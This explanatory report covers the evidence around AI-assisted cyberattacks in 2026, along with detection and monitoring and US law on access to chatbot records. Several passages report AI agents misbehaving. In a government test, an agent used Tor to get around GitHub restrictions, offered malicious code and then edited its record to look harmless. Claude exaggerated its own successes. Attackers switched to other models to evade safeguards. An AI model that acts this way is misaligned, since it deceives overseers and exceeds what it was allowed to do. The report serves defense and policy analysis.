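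Google and Microsoft can provide another kind of evidence because they also run email and cloud services that attackers target. Early in 2026, Google published a tracker of attempts to copy AI models. In July, Microsoft described an attack method, which it calls CaptiveCrunch, that Anthropic says GTG-20006 used. The attackers broke into companies that run hotel Wi-Fi and redirected guests to servers that tried to install malware. Microsoft's report supports Anthropic's description of the method, although a victim's machine wouldn't necessarily show that the attackers had used Claude. According to a headline in OKdiario, Microsoft has also detected AI agents that search the code-sharing site GitHub for exposed passwords and keys and use them to take data from Microsoft's cloud.

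### What a company's own cases can't show

Anthropic says that the cases in its September report "aren't typical misuse", because it chose the most notable and novel ones. The cases show that a certain kind of attack has happened, but not how common it is. Even the 832 accounts in the study by Guru and colleagues are a selected group, because the study included only accounts with enough detail to match to the catalogue. A persistent attacker probably leaves more detail than someone who asks two questions and gives up.

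This makes the rise in high-risk accounts hard to interpret. Better detection of serious attackers could by itself produce the increase Anthropic reported, from 33% to 56%. For example, a service might have 1,000 minor attackers and 500 serious ones in each half of the year. In the first half, the company catches and documents 20% of each group, which gives 200 minor cases and 100 serious ones, so 33% are serious. In the second half, it still documents 200 minor cases but gets better at spotting serious attackers and documents 50% of them, or 250, so the serious share rises to 56%.

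Guru and colleagues accept that better detection may have contributed. They also found that attackers were asking for more help with work inside networks, such as listing a victim's user accounts, which suggests a real change. But nobody can separate the two causes without knowing how many attackers the company missed in each half.

A company also has a limited view of what happens outside its service. CNA's *Russian fake think-tank with real employees exposed in 'most complex' influence operation* describes propagandists who asked ChatGPT to find events they could take credit for, including ones they had nothing to do with. OpenAI couldn't confirm all the claims in the propagandists' internal reports. Criminals who want to impress a boss or a buyer have similar reasons to exaggerate.

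Claims about how much the model helped are weaker still. Anthropic says the activist and the ShinyHunters affiliates ran campaigns that would have needed many skilled people a year earlier. That is plausible, but it rests on expert judgement, not an uplift trial.

Commercial interests also affect what companies publish. A report on a foiled attack makes the company look vigilant, and Anthropic uses the GTG-1002 case to argue that defenders need Claude. But admitting that spies used its product for an attack is embarrassing, which gives a company a reason to publish nothing. Governments would learn more if companies regularly reported the same few figures, such as how many accounts they flagged, investigated and banned, how long detection took, and how many bans they reversed. An outside auditor could check a random sample.

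### Why most alarms are false

Even a very accurate classifier produces mostly false alarms when attackers are rare. Suppose 1,200 of a service's 1.2 billion users are attackers, and a classifier flags 99% of the attackers and 0.1% of everyone else. It would catch 1,188 attackers but also flag about 1.2 million innocent people, so only about one alert in a thousand would be correct.

If each alert took half an hour to review, the whole set would take about 600,000 hours, or a year's work for roughly 375 people. The company would need far more reviewers if it produced this many alerts every month. It can reduce the load by running a second automated check on the flagged accounts. In the table, this check is assumed to keep 90% of the attackers and 1% of the innocent users, and human reviewers are assumed to keep 95% and 1% of those who remain.

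| Stage | Attackers still flagged | Innocent users still flagged | Share of alerts that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| First automated check | 1,188 | 1,200,000 | 0.1% |
| Second automated check | 1,069 | 12,000 | 8% |
| Human review | 1,016 | 120 | 89% |

The second check cuts the reviewers' work to about 6,500 hours, which four people could do in a year, but more attackers go undetected. By the end, the company has missed 184 attackers, compared with 12 after the first check, and has still wrongly accused 120 people.

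These results depend on the second check making different mistakes from the first. If both read the same requests, a security tester who asks for an exploit will probably look suspicious to both. If the second check wrongly flagged half the innocent users it reviewed instead of 1%, about 600,000 would remain, and only one alert in 560 would be correct. A check that uses other evidence, such as the account's payment history or its links to banned accounts, is therefore more valuable than another classifier that reads the same text.

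The 0.1% in the example is the chance of wrongly flagging a user, not a request. If a classifier wrongly flagged 0.1% of harmless requests, and its errors were independent, someone who sent 1,000 harmless requests would have a 63% chance of being flagged at least once. An agent can send that many in a single job, so a classifier with a low false-alarm rate per request can still wrongly flag most heavy users.

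The certainty a company needs depends on what it does with the alert. Wrongly blocking one request may delay a customer by a few minutes, while wrongly closing an account could halt a business. A company can therefore reasonably block a request on evidence that would be far too weak to justify banning the customer or calling the police.

### Limits that better classifiers won't remove

The wholesaler's security consultant might ask a model to scan the remote-access server, check whether it has a known flaw and write an exploit to prove the flaw can be used. The extortion group would ask for the same things. Only the consultant has the wholesaler's permission, and the code doesn't show this. The Frontier Model Forum says effective screening often needs other clues, such as who the user is and what kind of system they are targeting. But the operators of GTG-1002 also claimed to be testers,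 and a company can't easily check such claims for millions of users.

The evidence may also be spread over many accounts. Anthropic says that the Chinese AI company Moonshot secretly passed almost 300,000 of its own customers' requests to Claude in ten days, through 5,380 fraudulent accounts. If the requests were spread evenly, each account sent fewer than six a day. This wasn't a hacking campaign, but if hackers divided an attack in the same way, each account would look just as unremarkable on its own. Companies therefore try to work out which accounts belong together.

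No AI company can monitor its competitors' services. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2026) notes that attackers seldom stick to one platform and may use different AI models at different stages. One company might see someone researching a target's staff while another sees a request for an exploit, and neither would recognise the attack. Sharing information helps. When Anthropic found a fraudulent dating operation that used Claude for conversations and other companies' models for images and suggested replies, it told those companies. But privacy law and commercial secrecy restrict what companies can share, and a company has to suspect misuse before it knows what to share.

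Some business customers have contracts that stop the AI company from keeping their requests. Hospitals, banks and law firms have good reasons to want this. An automated filter can still check each request as it arrives, but nobody can later compare that request with other conversations unless the contract allows the company to keep flagged material. If a victim reports an intrusion two months afterwards, the company may have no record of what the model did.

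Many people also reach a model through another business, such as an app maker or a reseller, so the AI company sees that business's account and not the person using it. An honest reseller can help identify the user, but a fraudulent one may be selling access to stolen accounts. The activist in Anthropic's September report worked for a month entirely with stolen API keys, which are long passwords that let a customer's software use a model. ShinyHunters affiliates used a key stolen from one victim for about three weeks to attack others. Such attacks appear in the AI company's records under the name of the key's owner, so an investigator who traces the account will find another victim. Closing the account stops the attacker but may cut off the owner's legitimate software.

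### Verified access for defenders

If a company can't tell defenders from attackers by their requests, it can ask defenders to prove who they are. Anthropic handles riskier requests that could serve either side through its Cyber Verification Program, which lets approved defenders keep using its models for this work. OpenAI has a similar program called Daybreak Blue. When OpenAI announced Astra's safeguards, it planned to give the model's most advanced hacking abilities to a small group of testers first, and then to more defenders through Daybreak Blue. Everyone else gets a version that refuses more requests.

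Verification should also reduce false alarms, because security professionals send many of the innocent requests that look like attacks. In the earlier example, if verification removed nine out of ten false alarms and no attacker got approved, the first check would flag 120,000 innocent users along with the 1,188 attackers. About one alert in a hundred would then be correct instead of one in a thousand, but the company would still need the later checks.

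The burden falls mostly on people who find it hard to prove that they are defenders. A bank's security department can supply contracts and references, but the wholesaler may have one IT employee with no security qualifications, and a volunteer who maintains an open-source project may have no employer to vouch for them. The Frontier Model Forum warns that strict requirements can shut out smaller organisations. Checking applicants by hand is slow, and looser rules would let in more people with forged credentials.

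Defenders without approval have to work with the stricter version. OpenAI said it expected Astra's safeguards to cause more friction at launch than it ultimately wants. The safeguards can slow or stop legitimate work, including long-running tasks with no obvious connection to security. A defender whose agent stops halfway through an investigation may fall hours behind an intruder who is using another model.

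Approval also goes out of date when people change jobs, and an employee with legitimate credentials can still misuse them. A stolen verified account is worth more to a criminal than an ordinary one because it has fewer restrictions and a trusted name. Criminals already look for this kind of access. According to Anthropic, GTG-50020 attacked AI vendors to try to reach an unreleased Claude model, and the more than a dozen routes it tried all failed. Companies therefore have to keep monitoring approved customers, even though a defender's normal work will set off many of the same alarms as an attack.

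## What victims, defenders and investigators see

An AI company can read an attacker's requests but may never learn whether the attack worked. A victim such as the food wholesaler can find out what happened on its own machines, but its network receives only the resulting commands, not the attackers' instructions to the model. A command looks the same whether a person, an ordinary script or an AI agent chose it.

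### Signs of an AI attacker

If the wholesaler hires investigators after the ransom note appears, they can study the requests sent to the remote-access server, the login times of the clerk's account, the commands run on each machine and any files the intruder left behind.

They would probably look at speed first. Many of the attacks in autumn 2026 involved ARTEX, a framework that connects AI agents to ordinary hacking tools. A developer known as Autumn-27 released it in July for authorised security testing, and attackers were using it by August. Some attackers went from choosing a target to gaining privileged access in under three hours, according to an FBI alert described in Infosecurity Magazine's *FBI Highlights Growing Abuse of AI-Driven Pentesting Framework ARTEX* (2026). In another campaign that Microsoft linked to ARTEX, sign-in attempts peaked at 2,900 a minute, according to TechRadar's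 *Hundreds of copies of Chinese-made ARTEX hacking tools leaked online* (2026).

An attack that runs faster than any person can type must be automated, but it doesn't necessarily involve AI, because programs that try passwords at high speed are much older than language models. A slow attack could still involve AI, since GPT-6 Astra typically needed almost two days for the Zero Energy range, and an attacker can tell an agent to wait between steps.

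Traffic volume has the same weakness. The FBI says ARTEX produces noisy traffic that may set off alerts, but an ordinary scanner can do the same. A more useful sign is an intruder who reads an error message, changes method within seconds and does this dozens of times in a row. A script can do this only if its author anticipated each error, and a human expert would take longer.

Investigators may also examine the intruder's code. Sysdig, a cloud security company, investigated an attacker who went from stealing login details to running code in the victim's Amazon cloud account in eight minutes. Sysdig took this speed, along with the code's explanatory comments and thorough error handling, as strong signs that a language model wrote the code. But careful programmers also write code like this, and an attacker can ask a model to leave out the comments. Even if a model wrote the code, a person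 may have run it.

The best evidence is usually a trace of a particular tool. If the attack on the wholesaler came from a server that openly displays an ARTEX control panel, the attacker probably had ARTEX but may have used something else for this attack. The internet-scanning company Censys found 1,465 machines with an exposed ARTEX panel, and 155 of them also ran at least one other tool or program that Censys classes as a threat.

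Even proof that the attacker used ARTEX would not identify the model, because ARTEX doesn't include one and can use Claude, GPT, DeepSeek and several others. The group that attacked South Korean banks relied mainly on a DeepSeek model but also ran Claude Code and Grok.

The evidence about who gave the orders is weaker still. Amazon linked a set of ARTEX campaigns to China-connected groups with "moderate confidence". Cybernews' *AI agents stole API keys to bankroll a month of autonomous cybercrime* lists the reasons: instructions in simplified Chinese, clocks set to Chinese time, targets that matched Chinese interests, and tools that such groups favour. An impostor could fake the language and the clock settings. The choice of tools is weaker evidence each month, because anyone can now get a copy of ARTEX.

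Several weak signs together can make an AI attacker likely, but how likely depends on how common such attackers are. Suppose fast, error-free commands appear in 80% of intrusions by AI agents and 20% of all others. If agents carry out 30% of intrusions, an intrusion with this sign has a 63% chance of coming from an agent. If they carry out 5%, the chance is only 17%. Investigators don't know the real percentages, and the sign will become less useful as ordinary attack tools get faster.

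### Decoys and careless attackers

Researchers can learn more by letting attackers into a system built to watch them. Amazon runs MadPot, a network of tens of thousands of decoy servers that records almost 2 billion malicious interactions a day. Clubic's *Un agent IA a tenté de pirater un faux serveur d'AWS* (2026) describes one visitor to a decoy that offered tools for AI systems to use. The visitor read the list of tools, which had no public documentation, and took 348 milliseconds to pick the one that supplied fake cloud passwords. It tested the passwords within ten seconds, then carried out 94 actions in 12.7 minutes without a syntax error. It tried five ways of extracting the fake data, changing method after each failure.

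That is about one action every eight seconds, and a script could easily go faster. The choice of an undocumented tool and the changes of method are better evidence of an agent. Even with this evidence and a complete recording of the visitor's actions, Amazon had only moderate confidence that the visitor was an autonomous agent. The wholesaler's investigators have incomplete logs, so they should expect to be less sure.

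MadPot's larger numbers are for attacks *on* AI systems, and ordinary scanning programs may have made most of them. Attempts to exploit flaws in AI software rose from about 680,000 in the first quarter of 2026 to 6.2 million in the third, while attempts against other technology rose by 80%. Half of newly installed AI decoys now receive their first attack within 107 minutes, compared with 19.5 hours two years ago.

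Another group of decoys gave Amazon information that normally only an AI company has. From 3 October to 5 November, attackers used ARTEX agents to steal the keys that give software access to AI models, then used the stolen access to search for more keys. Some of the agents sent requests to decoys that posed as model services. A language model has no memory between requests, so the software around it has to send the history of the job each time. The decoys therefore received the agents' records of their campaigns, including hundreds of targets.

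The records don't show how many of those targets the agents broke into. Amazon could not check what the agents claimed to have done on other people's systems, according to IBTimes UK's *FBI Warns Hackers Are Using AI to Automate Attacks* (2026). There is good reason to doubt those claims, because Claude exaggerated its successes in the GTG-1002 campaign.

IT-Online's *How autonomous agents are being carrying out attacks* (2026) reports that the security company Check Point read the databases of ten ARTEX installations, which attackers had left open to the internet. In one cryptocurrency campaign, the operator set 292 objectives, and the agents exchanged 400,791 messages without further instructions, or nearly 1,400 per objective. The agents found serious flaws but earned the attacker nothing. They sometimes mistook a normal server reply for a successful theft.

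Three of the ten installations had American models set up. Check Point saw safeguards interfere with only one operator, who was using Anthropic's Opus 5.5 and then switched to more permissive Chinese models. Anthropic could have seen only the part of the attack before the switch, and the victim would have had no reason to notice that the model had changed.

This is the most direct evidence available on how attackers use agents, but it comes from ten operators who failed to secure their own servers. More careful attackers may choose different models, supervise their agents more closely or make more money.

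Counting installations doesn't reveal the number of attackers either. Censys found 1,465 machines, but about 650 of them sat in two blocks of identically configured hosting, which leaves roughly 815 that look distinct, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *ARTEX Offensive AI Tool Activity Far Exceeds Reported Campaigns* (2026). Check Point counted 1,608 live panels. Both counts include any security testers who use ARTEX legitimately and miss every attacker who keeps the panel private.

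The wholesaler could also set traps. The NCSC's advice of 24 November, summarised in Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Shares Guidance to Tackle Agentic Threat From ARTEX-Like Tools*, includes keeping detailed logs and planting "honeytokens", such as a fake administrator password stored where no employee would look. Anyone who tries the password is almost certainly an intruder, so false alarms are rare. The trap also wastes an agent's time and budget. It doesn't show whether the intruder is an agent or a person, but a defender could add a harmless written instruction that only a language model would be likely to follow. An attacker who expected this could filter out such text, so an intruder who ignored the instruction might still be an agent.

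### Who noticed, and when

Three incidents from 2026 show how much detection depends on who holds which records. In July, Hugging Face disclosed that someone had broken into its systems, and OpenAI then traced the attack to its own agents. Hugging Face had traces of the intrusion, and its disclosure gave OpenAI something to compare with its records of what the agents had done. If Hugging Face had kept quiet, the connection might have come to light later or not at all. A criminal running the same agents privately would have had no reason to come forward.

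In AISI's July tests, the operator was the first to notice a problem. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) explains that its security team received an alert on the morning of 28 July about data leaving a test system through Tor, a network that hides where internet traffic comes from. Staff began to review the agent's activity within minutes, found the malicious code it had offered to a public project on GitHub, and stopped every run within an hour of the alert. Staff identified all 19 unsanctioned actions, which occurred in 10 runs, only after going through all 122 runs.

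The response was fast, but the activity had begun on 25 July. AISI was relying on general network monitoring and had no real-time monitoring of the agents themselves. The agent had used Tor to get around restrictions on GitHub, and it might have gone undetected for longer if it had taken a less conspicuous route. AISI is now checking past evaluations for similar behaviour that it may have missed.

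The maintainer who refused the code could have taken the sender for a human fraudster. When someone challenged the code in public, the agent edited its earlier activity to look harmless. Only AISI's records could show that the sender was an AI agent in a government test.

In the third incident, an intruder accessed the Australian Medicare portal on 18 June, but the government was not told until 10 September, 84 days later. Evidence can disappear during such a delay. An organisation that deletes its logs after 60 days would have lost the records of 18 June by mid-August, and investigators who arrived in September might be unable to tell what the intruder took, let alone whether it was an AI agent.

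### The autumn attacks on governments

In November 2026, the European Commission, Britain and Canada each said that attackers had used AI against their systems. The three differed in how certain they were and how much they explained.

| Victim | Timing | What officials said about AI | Public basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| European Commission | Detected 22 October, confirmed publicly 19 November | AI tools were used | An internal investigation, with no technical details |
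| UK Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) | Services offline from 27 November | Signs indicate that AI tools enabled the attack | Speed and nature of the activity |
| Canadian government | Export-permit breach discovered 25 November, disclosed 30 November | Attackers appear to have used AI tools | None given |

The Commission made the firmest claim. Its spokesperson, Thomas Regnier, said the investigation had confirmed an AI-generated campaign that used a publicly available tool, according to Help Net Security's *European Commission confirms AI-generated cyberattack disrupted its systems* (2026). He would not name the tool or the attacker. An EU official told Politico that the tool was ARTEX and that CERT-EU, the EU institutions' cyber security service, had identified it, according to The Brussels Times' *European Commission confirms AI-assisted cyberattack on internal systems*. CERT-EU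 had already warned on 5 November of similar activity against the bodies it protects that was "highly likely" to involve ARTEX.

The identification of ARTEX is plausible, but its only public source is one unnamed official. It also doesn't establish which model ARTEX was using or how much a person directed it. The attack disrupted staff pay, leave and medical expense systems for around ten days. Regnier said there was no evidence of a data breach affecting the Commission's staff "as a whole", which doesn't rule out that the attackers took some people's data.

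Britain's claim that AI was used to attack its Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) relies on the signs that are hardest to interpret. Prime Minister Andy Burnham told a parliamentary committee on 30 November that the "speed and nature" of the activity indicated an attack enabled by AI tools, according to Daily Sabah's *Cyberattack on UK's pensions department 'enabled' by AI*. He may have seen better evidence in private, but the DWP had taken services offline only three days earlier, and the government named no tool, method or attacker. IBTimes UK's *DWP Cyber Attack Raises AI Threat Fears* (2026) rightly cautions against treating the assessment as a completed forensic finding. The DWP had found no evidence that customers' data was lost, and it was still paying pensions and benefits.

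Canada was more cautious about AI's role but soon gave more detail about the damage. The foreign ministry had found a breach of the online system that issues permits to trade controlled goods such as firearms. The breach affected 4,600 people or organisations and 125,000 documents, according to BetaKit's *AI-assisted cyberattack breached Canada’s military export system, government says*. Foreign minister Anita Anand said the wider activity on government networks appeared to come from attackers using AI-enabled tools. The government did not name a tool or an attacker, or connect the activity to the British or European attacks, according to WXXI News' *Canadian government detects suspected AI-assisted cyberattack* (2026).

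Canada had earlier warnings. In early October, the AI research firm Transluce told the government that an AI system seemed to have tried to breach Library and Archives Canada. The Canadian Centre for Cyber Security later warned that servers running ARTEX had been targeting Canadian organisations for months. MoneySense's *Canada hit by suspected AI-enabled cyberattack* points out that neither the Centre's warning nor the November statement attributes the activity inside government networks to ARTEX. The public evidence doesn't support treating the warnings and the breach as one campaign.

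The NCSC also reports a marked rise in AI-assisted attacks since September, with organisations in several sectors describing incidents involving frameworks like ARTEX. Its last annual figures stop at the end of August, before the rise. In that year it received 1,831 reports of attacks, of which 337 needed its support and 80 were nationally significant, according to ITPro's *‘AI is accelerating a cybersecurity problem many organizations already had’* (2026). Some of the rise may come from better recognition, since an organisation that has read about ARTEX is more likely to identify it in its logs.

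According to the NCSC, the weaknesses that attackers used were not new, and the frameworks gave them no abilities that ordinary attackers lacked. But the attacks had become faster, more persistent and cheaper. Knowing which flaw an intruder used therefore gives the wholesaler very little evidence of whether the intruder was an AI.

### What the FBI asks victims to report

A single victim may see only a few strange logins, but an agency that receives reports from many victims can notice that the logins came from the same servers. On 30 November, the FBI launched Countershift, a 90-day campaign to help organisations defend themselves against automated attacks. All 55 FBI field offices are taking part, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *FBI Launches Countershift to Combat AI-Driven Cyber-Attacks* (2026).

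Most of Countershift is advice on six areas of defence: responding to automated intrusions, protecting the passwords and keys that software uses, checking software updates, limiting what AI tools can do, confirming people's identities, and keeping essential services running during an attack. To prepare for automated intrusions, for example, the FBI wants organisations to decide in advance who can cut off a hijacked account. If an intruder can gain privileged access in three hours, a firm that takes four hours to find someone with that authority will be too late.

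The campaign also asks organisations to get to know their local FBI office before any incident and to report suspected intrusions promptly to that office or the bureau's Internet Crime Complaint Center, according to MeriTalk's *FBI Launches 90-Day Countershift Cyber Defense Campaign*. In its November alert, the FBI had already asked for technical evidence of ARTEX attacks. Such evidence is more useful than a victim's opinion that the intruder was an AI, because investigators can compare it with other cases.

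Collected reports still need careful reading. The FBI's alert cites an attack on customers of the backup service ConnectWise. One account of the alert says the attackers gained access to more than 2,250 customers' cloud environments, while IBTimes UK says that figure counts the environments they tried to sign in to, not those they breached. An official who mistook the attempts for break-ins could greatly overstate the harm.

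### What the US guidance asks of developers

In October, US agencies published ten voluntary practices on AI control incidents. The practices are meant to get operators to collect and share the evidence that victims lack.

NIST, NSA and CISA's *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (2026) first recommends ways to prevent incidents. Developers should tell an agent exactly what its task covers, give it only the access it needs and, where possible, let it connect only to approved addresses through a monitored gateway. They should also expect agents to find and exploit mistakes in these controls. Two of these measures address faults that AISI found in its own test, where agents had open internet access and no specific instruction against deceiving people.

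For detection, the practices recommend monitoring the model, the scaffold, the machine and the network. Agents should not be able to reach the logs or interfere with the monitors. Developers should also place "canaries" which, like the wholesaler's fake password, raise an alarm if an agent strays outside its permitted area.

After an incident, developers should keep enough material to reconstruct what happened, including the exact model version, time-stamped logs, the agent's written reasoning and any commands the controls rejected. National Law Review (2026) recommends that people verify the key facts and that developers cross-check them with models from a different family. Developers should also investigate similar agents, because they may share the same fault. Before restarting the agent, they can replay the incident to test whether the new controls would have caught it.

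The developer should then notify everyone whose systems the agent compromised or exploited, including those it used only as a route to somebody else, and share timelines and transcripts with their investigators. If an agent broke into the wholesaler to reach a supplier, the wholesaler would then learn who the intruder was. Under the practices, developers should also set up a channel for outsiders to report suspicious activity, though this will help victims only if they can work out which developer to contact.

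The developer first makes any reports the law requires, such as cyber incident reports to CISA and law enforcement. It should then voluntarily send details of control incidents and near-misses to CAISSI and the NSA's Super Intelligence Security Center. These reports should focus on what the agent did without authorisation and why, not only on which systems it compromised.

Near-misses are probably the most valuable part, because they have no victim to report them. If a gateway had blocked AISI's agent before it reached GitHub, nobody outside AISI could have noticed. But a developer has little commercial reason to volunteer an embarrassing event that nobody else knows about, and the practices set no penalty for keeping quiet or for waiting 84 days. The agencies also left severity scoring for future work, so two developers could report the same kind of event very differently.

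## What the law lets governments and companies look at and share

Reports of AI control incidents are voluntary, but older laws govern who may see much of the other evidence. Suppose the extortion group plans its attack on the food wholesaler in a long conversation with an American company's model, and a classifier flags it. The company might want to read the conversation and warn the police. The police might want to demand it, along with the group's other conversations, and an intelligence agency might want to collect everything the group sends. American law matters most because American companies run most of the leading closed models.

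### Reading the conversation

The Fourth Amendment to the US Constitution bans unreasonable searches and seizures, and the government needs a warrant from a judge for most searches. The amendment binds only the government, as the Supreme Court held in *Burdeau v. McDowell* in 1921, so an AI company that reads its customers' conversations for its own reasons can't violate it.

The Stored Communications Act of 1986, the main federal law on messages held by online services, doesn't stop an AI company from looking at the messages it stores. The act punishes people who break into stored messages but exempts conduct that the service provider authorises, according to the copy published by the law firm Combs Waterkotte. In practice, the main limits are the company's own promises, such as a contract with a bank that forbids the company to keep the bank's requests.

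A private search also affects what the police may do next. In *United States v. Jacobsen* (1984), Federal Express employees opened a damaged parcel, found bags of white powder and called in a federal drugs agent, who looked inside without a warrant. The Supreme Court allowed this because the agent's look revealed nothing that the employees hadn't already found. By the same reasoning, if an employee of the AI company reads the plan against the wholesaler and lawfully hands it over, an FBI agent can read the same passages without a warrant, but not the group's other conversations.

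Automated scanning complicates this rule. In *United States v. Ackerman* (2016), AOL's filter found that one picture attached to an email matched a known image of child abuse. AOL forwarded the email to the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children before anyone at the company had opened it. An analyst at the centre opened the email and all four attachments. A federal appeals court held that the centre was a government body, or at least acted as one, and that the analyst had carried out a search because she saw more than AOL had. Prosecutors could still use the evidence because a later ruling found that the investigators had acted in good faith.

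A hacking classifier only estimates a probability, so its alert gives less information about a conversation than AOL's match gave about the picture. If the company forwards a flagged conversation that no employee has read, an officer who opens it will probably learn far more than the company knew. The company can reduce the risk to a later prosecution by having someone read the relevant passages before forwarding the conversation.

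A company that searches its users' conversations can also become the government's agent. Courts ask how far officials encouraged or directed the search, and whether the company had its own reasons for it. A developer that looks for ransomware gangs because they harm its business is acting for itself. If the FBI gave it a list of things to look for, or Congress required it to scan every conversation, a defendant could argue that the government had searched millions of people without a warrant.

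Congress avoided this problem with child abuse images. The law requires companies to report the images they find, but expressly doesn't require them to search for any. A reporting duty for hacking could work the same way, although a company could then avoid having to report by searching less.

### Telling the police

Section 2702 of the Stored Communications Act generally forbids a covered service to reveal the contents of its customers' communications, as Counsel Stack's *Voluntary disclosure of customer communications or records* sets out. The company would need one of the statute's exceptions to send the group's conversation to the FBI. Four are worth considering:

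- **Emergency.** The company may tell the government if it believes in good faith that a danger of death or serious physical injury requires disclosure without delay. An attack on a hospital could qualify, but encrypting a wholesaler's invoices probably wouldn't.
- **Self-protection.** It may disclose what it must to protect its own rights or property. This suits a case of stolen access keys better than an attack on somebody else.
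- **Accidental discovery.** It may give the police contents that it obtained inadvertently and that appear to concern a crime. A company that runs classifiers to find such conversations will struggle to call the discovery inadvertent.
- **Consent.** It may disclose with the consent of the sender or the intended recipient. The company can argue that the group consented by accepting its terms of service, or that the company was itself the recipient of the prompts.

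In the wholesaler's case, consent is probably the company's best argument, at least if its terms say plainly that it reports suspected crimes. Claiming to be the recipient is riskier. If a court accepted that claim, the Act would let an AI company hand over any customer's conversations for any reason.

The Act treats account records, such as an email address or payment details, differently. A company may give them to any private person or business, but it needs an exception to volunteer them to the government. It can therefore share the group's account records more easily with a competitor than with the FBI.

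### Does the 1986 Act cover chatbots?

All this assumes that the Act applies to AI companies. It covers electronic communication services, which let users send or receive messages, and remote computing services, which store or process data for the public. Lawfare argues that Congress defined both broadly so that the law would still apply as technology changed.

Pfefferkorn (2026), in *Applying Federal Digital Communications Privacy Law to Hosted AI Models*, concludes that both prompts and replies are protected contents. For more than 20 years, courts have accepted that data passing between a person's browser and a website's server is an electronic communication, even though nobody at the other end reads it. She sees no reason to treat a chatbot differently. A panel described in Perkins Coie's *Old Doctrines, New Terrain* also thought many chatbots probably fall into both categories.

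The main difficulty is the Act's wording on remote computing services. It protects data that a company holds solely to provide storage or processing, but not data whose contents the company may use for other services. An AI company that trains new models on its customers' conversations arguably uses them this way. In 2024, a California appeals court used similar reasoning to deny the Act's protection to messages on Snapchat and Meta's services, and the state's supreme court then agreed to review the case. If that reasoning prevailed, a customer's training setting could determine whether federal law protects their conversations.

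If the wholesaler sued the attackers and demanded their conversations from OpenAI, the Act would probably block the demand because it makes no exception for civil subpoenas, according to Colorado Lawyer's *From Prompt to Production*. The wholesaler could still ask for account records, or wait for prosecutors to produce the conversations in court.

### Demanding it

Section 2703 of the Act, reproduced in Counsel Stack's *Required disclosure of customer communications or records*, sets out how the authorities can force a company to hand over data. They need stronger justification to get more revealing data.

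| What the police want | Example | What they need |
|---|---|---|
| Basic account details | Name, payment method, assigned internet addresses, session times | A subpoena |
| Other records without content | Probably the number of requests and the model used | A court order, based on specific facts that show relevance |
| Prompts and replies | The plan against the wholesaler | A warrant, based on probable cause |

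Read literally, the Act doesn't require the police to get a warrant for contents stored for more than 180 days. McCutcheon (2024) argues that this rule is both confusing and unconstitutional. In *United States v. Warshak* (2010), a federal appeals court ruled that the police need a warrant for the contents of emails, and large technology companies have insisted on warrants for contents since then. Pfefferkorn notes that OpenAI's policy requires a warrant or its equivalent, while xAI's policy also mentions subpoenas and court orders.

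Investigators can also send a company a preservation request without a judge's approval. The company must then keep its existing records for 90 days, and investigators can extend this period once. If the wholesaler reports the attack quickly, the FBI can use this to preserve the evidence while it applies for a warrant. The request can't recover records the company has already deleted.

### What the Constitution adds

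If courts decided that the Act doesn't cover chatbots, the police might still need a warrant under the Fourth Amendment. But under the third-party doctrine, people lose Fourth Amendment protection for information they voluntarily give to someone else. The Supreme Court applied the doctrine to a customer's bank records in 1976. Taken literally, it would also cover everything people type into a chatbot.

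*Carpenter v. United States* (2018) limited the third-party doctrine. The Court held that police had needed a warrant to obtain 127 days of records showing which phone masts a suspect's phone had used, because the records were so revealing and people need to carry phones to take part in modern life. The Congressional Research Service's *Artificial Intelligence and the Fourth Amendment* (2026) stresses that the Court called its decision narrow, and that as of May 2026 no federal court appeared to have ruled on whether it extends to chatbot histories.

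The U.S. Supreme Court went further in *Chatrie v. United States* on 29 June 2026. Police looking for a man who had robbed a credit union in Virginia had made Google search its location records for phones near the scene. The justices held 6 to 3 that obtaining these records was a search, even though they covered only a few hours, as NC Criminal Law's *Supreme Court Rules that a Geofence Warrant Is a Search* (2026) notes. The Court compared the records with emails, documents and photographs that a user "reasonably views as his own" even when Google stores them.

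That comparison seems to fit a chat history at least as well as a record of someone's movements. In *ChatGPT, Claude, and the Fourth Amendment*, Suarez and Mieczkowski (2026) think the case for requiring a warrant is strong, but they base it on both *Warshak* and *Chatrie* because *Chatrie* concerns only location. Agents could weaken the argument because, as the Perkins Coie panel pointed out, a court may find that a user had less reason to expect privacy when an agent passes data through several outside tools.

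The Constitution may not protect foreign attackers. The Supreme Court held in 1990 that the Fourth Amendment didn't protect a foreigner without substantial ties to the United States against a search abroad. But the Stored Communications Act applies to customers of any nationality, so the FBI should still get a warrant for a Russian gang's conversations with an American chatbot.

### Searching for an unknown user

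Investigators often have a piece of evidence but no suspect. They might find a distinctive script on the wholesaler's server and ask every AI company which customer's conversation contains it. Lawyers call this a reverse warrant, because it starts with the data and works back to a person.

The first known federal warrant for ChatGPT data sought the account behind two prompts. Stanford CIS (2025) recounts that an undercover agent was talking online to the unidentified administrator of several child abuse sites, who mentioned that he used ChatGPT. The administrator shared two unusual prompts, one about Sherlock Holmes meeting Q from Star Trek, along with the replies. According to the Congressional Research Service, prosecutors used these to describe the account and got a warrant for the user's name, internet addresses and session history. The warrant sought only one person, but if OpenAI can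 find one account this way, it can probably find every account that entered a given prompt.

In the wholesaler's case, a search for a long, unique script might also return just one account, but a search for everyone who asked about flaws in a popular remote-access server would return thousands of accounts, including those of people who defend it. In 2024, a federal appeals court struck down a geofence warrant because it was as indiscriminate as the general warrants that the Fourth Amendment was written to prevent. *Chatrie* didn't settle the matter, because the justices left lower courts to decide whether the warrant in that case was valid, as Paul Weiss' *Supreme Court Geofence Ruling Expands Constitutional Privacy Protection for Electronic Records* explains.

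Companies can also limit what governments can obtain by changing how they store data. Pfefferkorn reports that geofence requests grew to more than a quarter of all the US warrants Google received, and that Google eventually changed how it stored location data so that it could no longer answer them. AI companies could do something similar, but they would lose the records that let them connect an attacker's accounts.

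### Which crimes

Executive Order 14409, which set up the US testing framework, also directs the Attorney General in Section 4 to prioritize prosecuting people who use AI to break into or damage computers. The Federal Register text names three existing laws, on identity fraud, computer crime and wire fraud. Section 4 also covers people who use AI during a break-in to commit another crime, or who use AI agents to take data unlawfully for a later crime.

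The order creates no new offence and gives investigators no new way to get evidence. The three laws do not require prosecutors to prove that the attacker used AI, which helps prosecutors because the signs of an AI intruder on a victim's machines are ambiguous. A jury needs to know who broke in, and that person's conversations with a model may be the best evidence of intent.

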